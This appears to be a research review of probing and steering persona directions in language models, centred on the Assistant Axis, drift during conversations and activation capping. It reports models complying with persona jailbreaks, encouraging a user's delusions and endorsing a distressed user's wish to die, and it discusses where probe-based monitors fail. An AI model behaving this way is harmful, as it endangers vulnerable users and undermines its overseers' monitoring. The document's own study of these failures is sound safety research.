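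Forecasts miss modes that form while the model writes, such as the spontaneous deception that Luikham studied. Many persona studies, including that of Lu and colleagues, therefore average the activations over all tokens of the reply. Averaging reduces the effect of individual words, but the result still reflects the reply's vocabulary and can hide a brief change. The linear score of the averaged activations equals the average of the token scores, so if a 200-token reply switches to pirate speech for its last 20 tokens, its score moves only about a tenth of the way towards the pirate score.

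Researchers can also read a token inside the reply, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, but a probe may then detect the word itself. Chun and colleagues avoided this by reading the token just before each result appeared. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of true and false statements, describes a similar problem. At the last word, activations for statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether or not the statements were true. The study therefore uses activations at the full stop, which is the same token in every statement. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues likewise read the marker that ends a message.

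The choice of tokens can change the strength of a result more than its content. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, then measured how the persona changed the relations between concepts such as good and strong. The changes measured at the last prompt token correlated at 0.95 with those measured by averaging over every token after the system prompt, but the latter were about half as large. Mahadik and Skapars, who average over replies, report that reading the last token may transfer better, though they have not compared the two systematically. Saving both the last prompt token and the reply average takes little extra work and lets researchers compare what the model was about to do with what it did.

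### Which layer to read

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, looked for the layers at which personas differ most. They used 14 personas, covering political views, ethical theories and the Big Five personality traits, with 300 statements that fit each persona and 300 that don't. They fed the statements to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Granite 7B and Mistral 7B, recorded the last token's activations at every layer, and reduced them to a few main components. They conclude that the personas differ greatly only in the final third of the layers.

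Their figures support the weaker claim that, for the five personality traits in Llama 3, the two groups became more distinct with depth but were already fairly distinct near the start. The distance between the groups' centres grew from about 0.4 at layer 1 to about 27 at layer 31, but distances also grow when activations as a whole get larger, which they usually do with depth. The silhouette score does not depend on scale. It compares how close each point is to its own group and to the other group, and is near 0 when the groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. It rose from between 0.50 and 0.64 at layer 1 to about 0.80 at layer 31.

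Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, also found trait information in early layers. They gave models the 60 items of a Big Five questionnaire and trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict which trait an item measures. Accuracy rose steeply and levelled off about a fifth of the way through the network. Harada and Hamada suggest that recognising a trait takes fewer layers than expressing it in a reply. Even if so, this doesn't explain the disagreement with Cintas and colleagues, whose models also read statements without replying. The different measures probably explain more of it, because a linear classifier can use a direction along which activations vary little, whereas the leading principal components show a persona clearly only if it accounts for much of the variation.

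Studies in which the model takes on a persona are more relevant to mode probes, and they point to layers in the middle of the network or somewhat later. Kozlowski and colleagues found that representations consistent with the persona formed after the halfway point, and used layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, computed a difference of means at every layer for six personas, such as evil and humorous. The direction changed gradually at first, turned sharply at one layer, and then stayed stable to the end. The sharp turn was at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, but at layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. A middle layer, which Lu and colleagues usually chose, would therefore fall before the turn in Qwen and after it in Llama.

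Researchers can try every layer and keep the best, as long as they choose it using separate data from the data they use to report accuracy. Suppose a probe is truly 80% accurate at each of 32 layers, and a researcher tests it at each layer on 100 replies. Each measured accuracy would typically be off by about 4 percentage points by chance, so if the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 88% on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

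To avoid choosing a probe's settings on its test data, researchers can split the data into three parts: one to fit the probe, one to choose its settings and one to test it. Gilg and colleagues used 4,000 tasks to fit their probe, 1,000 to choose the strength of its penalty and 1,000 to test it. They also chose the token and layer on held-out data. For a persona probe, the three parts should share no questions and, ideally, no system prompts. Fixing the layer in advance also avoids choosing it on the test data, but may miss the best layer.

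### Three ways to fit the direction

The difference of means is *v* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋, where *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the average activations of the two classes. It has no settings to tune. When the examples come in pairs, *v* equals the average difference within pairs, so anything both members of a pair share cancels out (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026).

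Logistic regression looks for the weights that best predict the labels. It converts a score into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)), and chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + *λ*‖*w*‖²

where *y* is 1 for one class and 0 for the other. The sum is large when the probe makes confident mistakes. The last term, the regularisation penalty, discourages large weights, and *λ* sets its strength. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses *λ* = 10 after rescaling every entry of the activations to the same spread. Without rescaling, the penalty falls hardest on entries that vary little, because they need large weights to have any effect.

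*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) calls the difference of means a pattern, because it shows how activations move when the concept changes, and a trained probe's weights a filter, because they show where the concept is easiest to read. A filter also cancels variation unrelated to the concept. For a probe fitted by least squares, the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹*v*, where *v* is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. In general, the pattern and filter point the same way only if activations vary equally in every direction.

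*The Geometry of Truth* applies the same correction, using the covariance within each class. It proves that the result is the logistic regression direction when data is unlimited and both classes have equal covariance. But if the classes are the same size, a very large penalty *λ* turns the logistic regression direction back towards the difference of means.

The difference of means and logistic regression can give almost identical or almost unrelated directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity between the two of 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model and 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more. In the experiment on contradictory instructions, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.07. The difference of means predicted the outcome with a peak accuracy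 of 0.81, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the covariance-corrected direction. The three peaks came at different layers (14, 20 and 26), so the best layer depends partly on the fitting method.

A filter's advantage can disappear when the data change. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares the filter with the difference of means on medical questions written in several styles. Their scores were mostly close, but in one style the difference of means did better on all four models, by an average of 0.07 AUROC.

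The difference of means also tends to vary less from sample to sample. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) studied pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They repeatedly split the topics in half, fitted a direction on each half and measured the cosine similarity between the two. The difference of means gave the more similar directions in all 23 comparisons, but even its directions could be unstable. For Yoruba in one Gemma model, the similarity was only 0.10, although a probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of messages correctly. An accurate probe therefore doesn't guarantee that another sample would produce the same direction. Logistic regression is a reasonable choice for a monitor that will run on data much like its training data, but the difference of means is safer if the contrast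 set is small or the direction itself matters.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs many personas but no labels that sort them into two classes. Researchers compute an average activation *v*ₚ for each persona and subtract the average over all personas, *v̄*. They find the direction *u* of length 1 that maximises Σₚ (*u*·(*v*ₚ − *v̄*))². This is the first principal component, the direction along which the personas differ most. PCA can reveal a contrast that nobody thought to label, and Mahadik and Skapars use its leading components as inputs to further probes. But the first component depends on which personas are included, and it may represent something else in another model. For detecting departures from the default assistant, Lu and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting the average role activation from the default assistant's. In their three models, the
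 resulting direction and the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two entries. Three assistant replies have activations (4, 1), (5, 2) and (3, 0), with average (4, 1). Three pirate replies have activations (0, 3), (1, 4) and (−1, 2), with average (0, 3).

- The difference of means is (4, 1) − (0, 3) = (4, −2).
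- Its length is √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.47, so the direction of length 1 is about (0.894, −0.447).
- The average assistant reply scores 4 × 0.894 − 1 × 0.447 ≈ 3.13.
- The average pirate reply scores 0 × 0.894 − 3 × 0.447 ≈ −1.34.
- The midpoint is 0.89, so the probe labels replies above 0.89 as assistant and the rest as pirate.

All six replies fall on the correct side. Suppose the second entry tracks reply length, and the pirate replies in this set happened to be longer. A long assistant reply with activation (4, 7) scores 4 × 0.894 − 7 × 0.447 ≈ 0.45, so the probe labels it as pirate, even though its first entry equals the assistant average and only its length is unusual.

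Matching the pairs in length fixes this. If the pirate replies are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 0), their average is (0, 1). The difference of means is then (4, 0), so the direction is (1, 0). The class averages score 4 and 0, so the midpoint is 2. The long assistant reply scores 4, so the probe now classifies it correctly.

Matching average lengths is not enough for logistic regression with a weak penalty. In the matched data, the two entries still rise together within each class, so a longer assistant reply also has a larger first entry. Logistic regression can widen the gap between the classes by subtracting length to cancel this shared variation. Its direction approaches (0.707, −0.707), where the matched assistant replies all score 2.12 and the pirate replies all score −0.71. But the long assistant reply scores −2.12, further from the other assistant replies than the pirate replies are. Adding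 one long reply of each kind to the training data, (4, 7) and (0, 7), turns the direction to about (0.99, −0.14), which gives length little weight. A contrast set for logistic regression therefore needs a range of lengths within each class as well as equal average lengths.

Length can dominate real directions too. Said and colleagues built a length direction by contrasting message pairs above and below the median word count, and compared it with their sentiment direction. In one model's averaged Yoruba activations, the sentiment direction at the most reproducible layer had a similarity of 0.997 to the length direction. Sentiment directions fitted at that layer on separate halves of the topics agreed at 0.943, so a reproducible direction can still capture length instead of sentiment. They decided to reject any layer where the similarity to length was 0.15 or more.

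### Thresholds and probabilities

The midpoint works well as a threshold if the two modes are equally common, their scores are equally spread out, and both kinds of error are equally serious. Logistic regression sets its own threshold through the constant *b*, so that a total score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Its probabilities reflect the mix of modes in the training data, and they can be far too close to 0 or 1 when the probe has many weights and few training examples.

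Platt scaling converts raw scores from any probe into probabilities. Researchers fit a logistic regression with the score *s* as its only input, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *c*)), where *a* and *c* are learned. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) applies Platt scaling to a classifier that produces only scores, using cross-validation so that the classifier isn't calibrated on the same examples used to fit it. The probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the replies that receive a probability of 0.8 are pirate replies.

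A probe calibrated on a balanced contrast set gives probabilities that are too high when the mode is rare. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of pirate replies and wrongly flags 5% of assistant replies. In a balanced set, about 95% of the flagged replies are pirate. If only one reply in a thousand is pirate in real use, fewer than 2% are. Researchers can correct the probabilities by adding the logarithm of the real odds, here log(1/999) ≈ −6.9, to *as* + *c*. For a monitor, it is often simpler to score a large sample of ordinary assistant replies and choose the threshold that flags as many as reviewers can handle, such as one in a thousand.

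### Guarding against an easy fit

With enough dimensions, a linear probe can separate almost any two groups. In two dimensions, a straight line can divide three points into any two groups as long as the points don't lie on one line, and the same holds for more points in more dimensions. Fitting a probe to output exactly 1 for one class and −1 for the other gives one equation per example, *w*·*h* + *b* = 1 or *w*·*h* + *b* = −1. If each activation has 4,096 entries, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, including *b*. With 200 replies, there are far more unknowns than equations, so a solution almost always exists, even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a difference between modes.

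Testing a probe on held-out prompts is the basic check for overfitting. Gilg and colleagues fitted a task-preference probe on Gemma-3-27B, and its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the measured preferences for held-out tasks. When they removed a whole topic, such as coding, from the training data and tested on that topic, the correlation was 0.83. On Qwen-3.5-122B, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.94 to 0.87. Most of what the probes learned therefore generalized across topics.

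Shuffling the labels tests the procedure. Researchers assign the existing labels to examples at random, repeat every step, including the choice of layer, and test on held-out data. Accuracy should fall to chance. If it doesn't, information has probably leaked between the training and test sets. Balp-Straffon and colleagues got between 0.494 and 0.498 from shuffled labels. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any confound, so a probe that relies only on length would pass this test.

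Researchers can detect confounds with a simple baseline. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a classifier on only the type of conflict, the style of the two instructions and which instruction was in the system prompt. It predicted the outcome with 80% accuracy, because models reliably follow some instructions over others. Their best probe reached 97%, which is therefore an improvement of 17 percentage points over this baseline, rather than 47 over chance. For a persona probe, researchers can fit the same kind of baseline to the number of tokens in each reply.

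Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags in held-out sentences, which it couldn't do with shuffled labels, but only by recognising individual words. A linear probe on the first layer scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its accuracy was much weaker evidence that the layer encodes parts of speech. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but the second looked better when judged by selectivity, at 31.4 points against 26.0.

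The random labels should depend on whatever a probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so one control gives all activations at the same position the same random label. A second control shuffles the real labels within each position. The probes beat the second control by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position. In a persona study, researchers could give each question a random label and apply it to every reply to that question. A probe that predicts these labels on new replies to the same questions has learned to recognise the questions.

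Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a different kind of probe scored 74% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on a control task must come from the probe alone. Activations contain the identity of each word, which makes random tags easier to learn.

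Random directions provide a baseline for the fitted direction. Researchers draw many directions at random, score the same held-out replies along each, and compare the AUROCs with the probe's. Since the sign of a random direction is arbitrary, an AUROC of 0.2 should count as 0.8. If many random directions separate the classes nearly as well as the probe, as may have happened with the sleeper agent detector, the fitted direction is not distinctive. The same comparison works for interventions. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports how much one standard step along a direction changes a model's preference for the answer "correct" over "incorrect", measured as a difference in log-odds. The change was 2.39 for the fitted direction, 0.002 for a direction fitted to shuffled labels, and 0.0001 for random directions.

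## Mapping many personas and locating the default assistant

Most of the directions described so far separate two modes that researchers chose in advance, such as a reckless adviser and a cautious one. A monitor for departures from the default assistant has to cover a wider range of characters, because nobody knows beforehand which one will replace it. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues addressed this by mapping several hundred characters and locating the default assistant among them. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Later studies have replicated parts of the work and revised its interpretation.

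### From 275 roles to role vectors

Lu and colleagues studied three chat models whose weights anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They adapted the persona vectors pipeline, replacing its pairs of opposed traits with a long list of characters:

1. Working with another model, Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles. Some are human, such as editor and gamer, and others are not, such as ghost and hive.
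2. Claude wrote five system prompts for each role.
3. They prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Every role got the same questions.
4. Each model answered every question under every system prompt, which makes 5 × 240 = 1,200 rollouts per role.
5. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, labelled each reply as fully playing the role, somewhat playing it, or not playing it.
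6. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply, then over all replies with the same role and label. The result is a role vector.

Each role could have two vectors, one for full role-play ("fully robot") and one for partial role-play ("somewhat robot"), for a maximum of 550. Some roles had too few replies with a given label, which left 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. The default assistant's position on the map is its average activation on the same questions.

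### The shape of persona space

Lu and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the role vectors. Four components accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These are small numbers for activations with thousands of entries, and Lu and colleagues describe persona space as fairly low-dimensional. But each role vector is an average over as many as 1,200 replies, which removes most of the variation between individual replies. On 18,777 assistant replies to real chat prompts, the components of persona space explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. The rest presumably reflects the replies' subject matter and phrasing.

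The first component has fantastical characters such as bard, ghost and leviathan at one end, and evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role aligned with this component in each model, then correlated these values across roles for each pair of models. Every correlation was above 0.92. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings such as swarm and hive to individuals such as teenager, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two models. Gemma's second component is different. The third components are even less similar across models.

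The default assistant is near one end of this map's first component and fairly central on the next nine. Lu and colleagues rescaled each component so that the two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. The assistant was only 0.03 from an end on the first component, and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end on the next nine. They then repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. The first component again had qualities expected of an assistant at one end, such as conscientious, methodical and calm, and qualities such as flippant and bitter at the other.

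The agreement between models is striking, but it doesn't settle whether the component represents character or writing style. All three models received the same roles, prompts and questions. Ghosts and bards speak in images and archaic phrases, while reviewers and consultants write orderly explanations, so the roles would rank similarly in every model even if the component tracked only theatrical prose.

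### Why the axis is a contrast with the default

Lu and colleagues could have used the first component as their probe. They chose the difference of means between the default and role-play instead, using only the fully role-playing vectors:

*v* = *μ*(default) − *μ*(roles)

They did this separately at every layer. A high score along *v* means that an activation resembles the default assistant more than it does the average role.

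The first component is less reliable than the contrast vector. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier relative of one of the three main models, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from others, and the default assistant was not at one end, but the contrast vector still worked. In the three main models, steering with either direction has similar effects, although the first component was less effective in a later experiment on preventing harmful answers. Lu and colleagues no longer describe the axis as the leading component of persona space in the abstract they published for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

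The default assistant scores higher on the contrast vector than the average role does by construction, so a high score for the default is not a finding. The assistant's extreme position on the first component is more informative, because that component was computed from the roles alone.

The contrast is also open to the instruction leak, because only the role replies follow an instruction to play a character.

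The axis does not depend much on which roles are sampled. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it for Qwen 3 32B from 30 randomly chosen roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs. A team can therefore build this probe for its own model with a small fraction of the original computation. But the 30 roles came from the original list of 275, so this doesn't show that a list with fewer supernatural characters and more ordinary jobs would give the same direction.

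### Movement along the axis during conversations

Lu and colleagues next measured how scores change over a conversation when nobody asks the model to play a role. The models under study had no system prompt, and other language models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) acted as users. The four domains were coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. For each domain, the researchers wrote five user backgrounds and generated 20 topics per background, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns.

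In coding and writing conversations, the average score mostly stayed within the assistant's range. In therapy and philosophy conversations, it fell much further towards the role-playing end, in all three models and with all three simulated users. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted most in philosophy. These conversations contained no role instruction, so the instruction leak cannot explain the falling scores.

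To find out what moves a reply along the axis, the researchers converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They then used each message's embedding to predict the position of the next reply. The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). When they predicted the change from the previous reply instead, R² was only 0.10.

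Messages that asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept scores high. Scores were low after users disclosed emotional distress, asked for a specific literary voice, or pressed the model to describe its inner experience. A plain-language summary by Anthropic, the AI company that employs three of the authors, gives an example of this pressure. A user accuses the model of "still performing" a routine about being constrained by its training.

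The regression suggests that each new message largely determines the model's position, rather than the model gradually drifting away from its persona and staying there. Another result is also consistent with this. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, its score dropped, but it returned to the assistant's range once the user switched to ordinary requests for explanations. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests, but it then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the rollouts.

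Both R² values are easy to overinterpret. Therapy and coding conversations have different average scores, so an embedding that identified only the domain would already predict some of the variation in position. Fitting the regression within each domain would show how much the individual message adds. We should also expect a low R² for changes if successive messages are alike. In a long therapy conversation, each message predicts roughly the same score as the one before, and the small remaining movements depend on factors that can't be inferred from the message. These results leave open whether drift is a true mode switch or a response to the subject.

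The stability of coding conversations may not extend to long sessions in which a model works as a coding agent. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations for changes in behaviour during such sessions. Some models drifted substantially, mainly in how they described their identity and in their register, while others drifted little. Summarising the earlier conversation to save space did not reliably reset the drift, but a single reminder of the intended persona largely did. *ContextEcho* measures drift in what models write, while Lu and colleagues measure activations, so both results could be right even for the same conversation. Session length could also explain the difference, since Lu and colleagues stopped after 15 turns.

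### Drift and harmful answers

A falling score matters more if it predicts bad behaviour. To test whether it does, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening turns spread widely along the axis. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer.

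The further the opening reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered harmfully. The correlation *r* was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Openings near the assistant end almost never led to harmful answers, but openings far from it had very mixed results. An opening near the assistant end therefore suggests that the model is probably safe on the next question, while one far from it suggests only that the usual protection may be missing.

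The researchers also give examples from longer conversations. In one, a simulated user insists that Qwen is conscious and mentions that family members are worried. Qwen hedges at first, but its score falls as the user pushes back, and it eventually calls the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama's score falls as a distressed user becomes attached to it, and it ends up endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind. Low scores and dangerous replies can therefore occur together, but these examples can't be used to estimate how often, because the researchers were looking for conversations that went wrong.

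### Steering towards and away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues also steered along the axis to test whether it influences behaviour, which correlations alone can't show. They began with 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which models usually play while still saying they are an AI. They asked questions such as "What is your name?" while pushing the activations away from the assistant end of the axis.

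With steering, all three models became more likely to adopt a new identity. Qwen originally answered the debugger prompt with its real name and developer, but when steered it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma mostly adopted non-human identities, while Llama adopted human and non-human ones about equally. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose in any role.

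The second test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks gave the model a persona willing to help with something harmful. Across 1,100 combinations of persona and question, they produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers significantly. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama was playing an eco-extremist asked to suggest ways to disrupt businesses, it proposed boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage. Steering away from the assistant raised the harmful rate only slightly, perhaps because it was already high.

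Yoo and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen using a different jailbreak translated into nine languages. Steering towards the assistant lowered the share of clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23%, and steering away raised it to 58%.

### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every reply, including those that need no correction, and strong steering can damage a model's abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore designed activation capping, which changes an activation only when its score is too low:

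*h* ← *h* − min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0) *v*

Here, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1.

- *h*·*v* is the activation's score on the axis.
- *τ* is the lowest score the researchers allow.
- *h*·*v* − *τ* is positive when the score is above this limit and negative when it is below.
- min(…, 0) replaces positive values with 0, so activations above the limit do not change.
- For an activation below the limit, subtracting the negative value times *v* adds exactly the amount that is missing.

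Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum score. Suppose *τ* is 3. If an activation scores 1, then min(1 − 3, 0) = −2, and the formula gives *h* + 2*v*, which scores 3. If it scores 5, then min(5 − 3, 0) = 0, and the activation stays the same. The method changes an activation only along *v*, so most of what the model has computed about the topic should survive.

Capping one layer had too little effect, so the researchers capped several neighbouring layers, each with its own axis and limit. They tried different groups of layers and four limits, taken from the distribution of scores in 912,000 rollouts. The best results came from capping layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, with the limit at the 25th percentile.

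Harmful answers to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% at these settings, though Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The jailbreaks originally worked 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave success rates of about 26% to 35%. Performance held up on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, arithmetic problems and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. The true benefit may be somewhat smaller than reported because the researchers chose the best settings using the same tests.

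Capping also improved the models' replies in conversations that had gone wrong. When Lu and colleagues replayed the users' messages with the cap on, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised the distressed user's messages as signs of a crisis. However, a real user would probably have replied differently to the capped model, so a replay can't show how the whole conversation would have gone.

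At the chosen limit, capping probably affects more behaviour than Anthropic suggests when it describes the method as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour alone. Lu and colleagues point out that the 25th percentile is close to the default assistant's average score. If ordinary assistant replies are spread evenly around that average, the cap would alter roughly half of them. The benchmark results suggest that these changes do little harm, but the cap also acts when the model is still in its assistant persona.

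### Distance from the assistant is not harm

The axis measures how closely the model resembles its usual character, not how well it behaves. Steering towards the assistant makes models safer, but moving away from it can lead to better or worse characters. In the experiment on harmful answers, the roles angel and demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

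The geometry of smaller models fits this interpretation. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* compares an assistant axis with a refusal direction. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Its cosine similarity with the assistant axis was −0.118 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.060 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the two are nearly perpendicular. The axis was also nearly perpendicular to a direction for a compliant persona, with similarities of 0.100 and 0.127. A monitor based on the axis alone would therefore provide little information about whether a request is harmful or whether the model is unusually willing to comply. A developer who wants to detect harm should combine it with a probe for harm.

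Even as a measure of distance from the assistant, the score depends on the language used to build the axis. Yoo and colleagues built a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. The other 30 axes had an average cosine similarity of 0.743 with the English one, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Sampling noise explains only part of the gap, since two independent Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886 with each other. Similarity to the English axis was generally lower for languages with less text on the web, but it was also low for Chinese, at 0.62, which is among the languages with the most text.

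Yoo and colleagues projected the model's default replies in every language onto the English axis. On average, only the English replies were above the English cap. The model was also behaving as its default self in the other 30 languages, but a monitor using the English threshold would have flagged it as having left its persona, and the cap would have altered its activations.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that the default assistant lies closer to role-play in languages with little training text, which would help explain why jailbreaks work better in those languages. But changing the language may instead shift activations along the English axis for reasons unrelated to persona. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers than steering along the English axis, which is modest evidence that the language's own axis is the better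 one to use. Because the difference is small, much of what the English axis controls must be common to all the languages.

### Before assistant training

Lu and colleagues repeated the mapping with the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has been through pretraining but not post-training, to see whether the axis already exists there. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat version, and the two models' vectors for the same role had similarities above 0.99. They conclude that these axes probably form during pretraining and remain after post-training.

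The researchers recorded the base model's activations as it read replies written by the chat model, so both maps come from identical text. If the components partly reflect theatrical or orderly prose, they would match for that reason alone. The result shows that a base model distinguishes a ghost's replies from a consultant's, which is unsurprising for a system trained to predict text, but not that it organises its own writing around an assistant-like character.

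The 0.99 figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because raw activations usually share a large common component that can make even the vectors for two different roles very similar. The similarities between principal components are more useful because the researchers removed the average first.

A steering experiment provides better evidence. Lu and colleagues took the axis from chat models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant produced more supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious ones. The axis therefore already affected what kind of speaker the base models wrote as. None of the openings mentioned an AI, which fits Lu and colleagues' view that the assistant grew out of helpful human characters and became an AI later.

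In May 2026, Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided the problem of borrowed text by having base models write their own. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex, for example as someone who intends to cause harm, and a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. The model continued the text, and they computed vectors from its continuations at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B.

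The early vectors that could steer the finished chat model had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors at the end of pretraining. Traits developed at different speeds. The evil vector reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had barely any effect even at the end of pretraining. In a second model, Apertus-8B, vectors existed at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, but most of its evil vectors from pretraining had almost no effect on the finished chat model.

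These results don't rely on text from a chat model, but they cover only four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not trace the Assistant Axis, and the direction for the default assistant could have developed differently from the direction for rudeness. Researchers could test this directly by applying the same method to Lu and colleagues' roles and checking whether helpful professionals and fantastical characters still separate along the first component.

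### Role-play and storytelling

The Assistant Axis treats role-play as a departure from the assistant. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for components of the assistant that remain active when a model plays a role. They studied Gemma-3-4B in three settings: replying as the default assistant, playing a role (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy), and writing a story with characters. The user messages in the first two settings expressed 25 emotions, from anger to joy.

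The researchers filtered tens of thousands of components, or features, down to 108, 225 and 196 at an early, a middle and a late layer. They labelled each one by steering with it and examining the output. At these layers, the assistant setting shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the role-play setting, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the story setting. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every persona, including the dog. Danilov and colleagues conclude that personas keep a core of the assistant's features and add others, while story characters lack this core.

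Part of this overlap comes from the design. Many of the assistant and role-play samples shared a user message and differed only in the system prompt, whereas the story samples began with a request for a story. A feature for comforting the user is clearly useful in the first two settings but not in the third. The steering results are more convincing. Steering with features for the assistant's habits, such as offering help or reassurance, mostly changed how the assistant and the personas spoke but not how characters in stories did.

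The researchers also found two features that separate the default assistant from both of the other settings. They associate these features with what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes from inside a character or scene instead of describing it from outside. The table gives the share of samples in which each feature was active at least once.

| Setting | Feature active at the start of a narrative | Feature active during a character's speech |
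|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| English teacher | 98.3% | 45.0% |
| Janitor, robot and dog | 90.8% to 100% | 97.5% to 100% |
| Story on request | 100% | 100% |
| Continuing a given story | 20.5% | 100% |

Danilov and colleagues found that suppressing these features made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a character, while amplifying them made its prose more literary.

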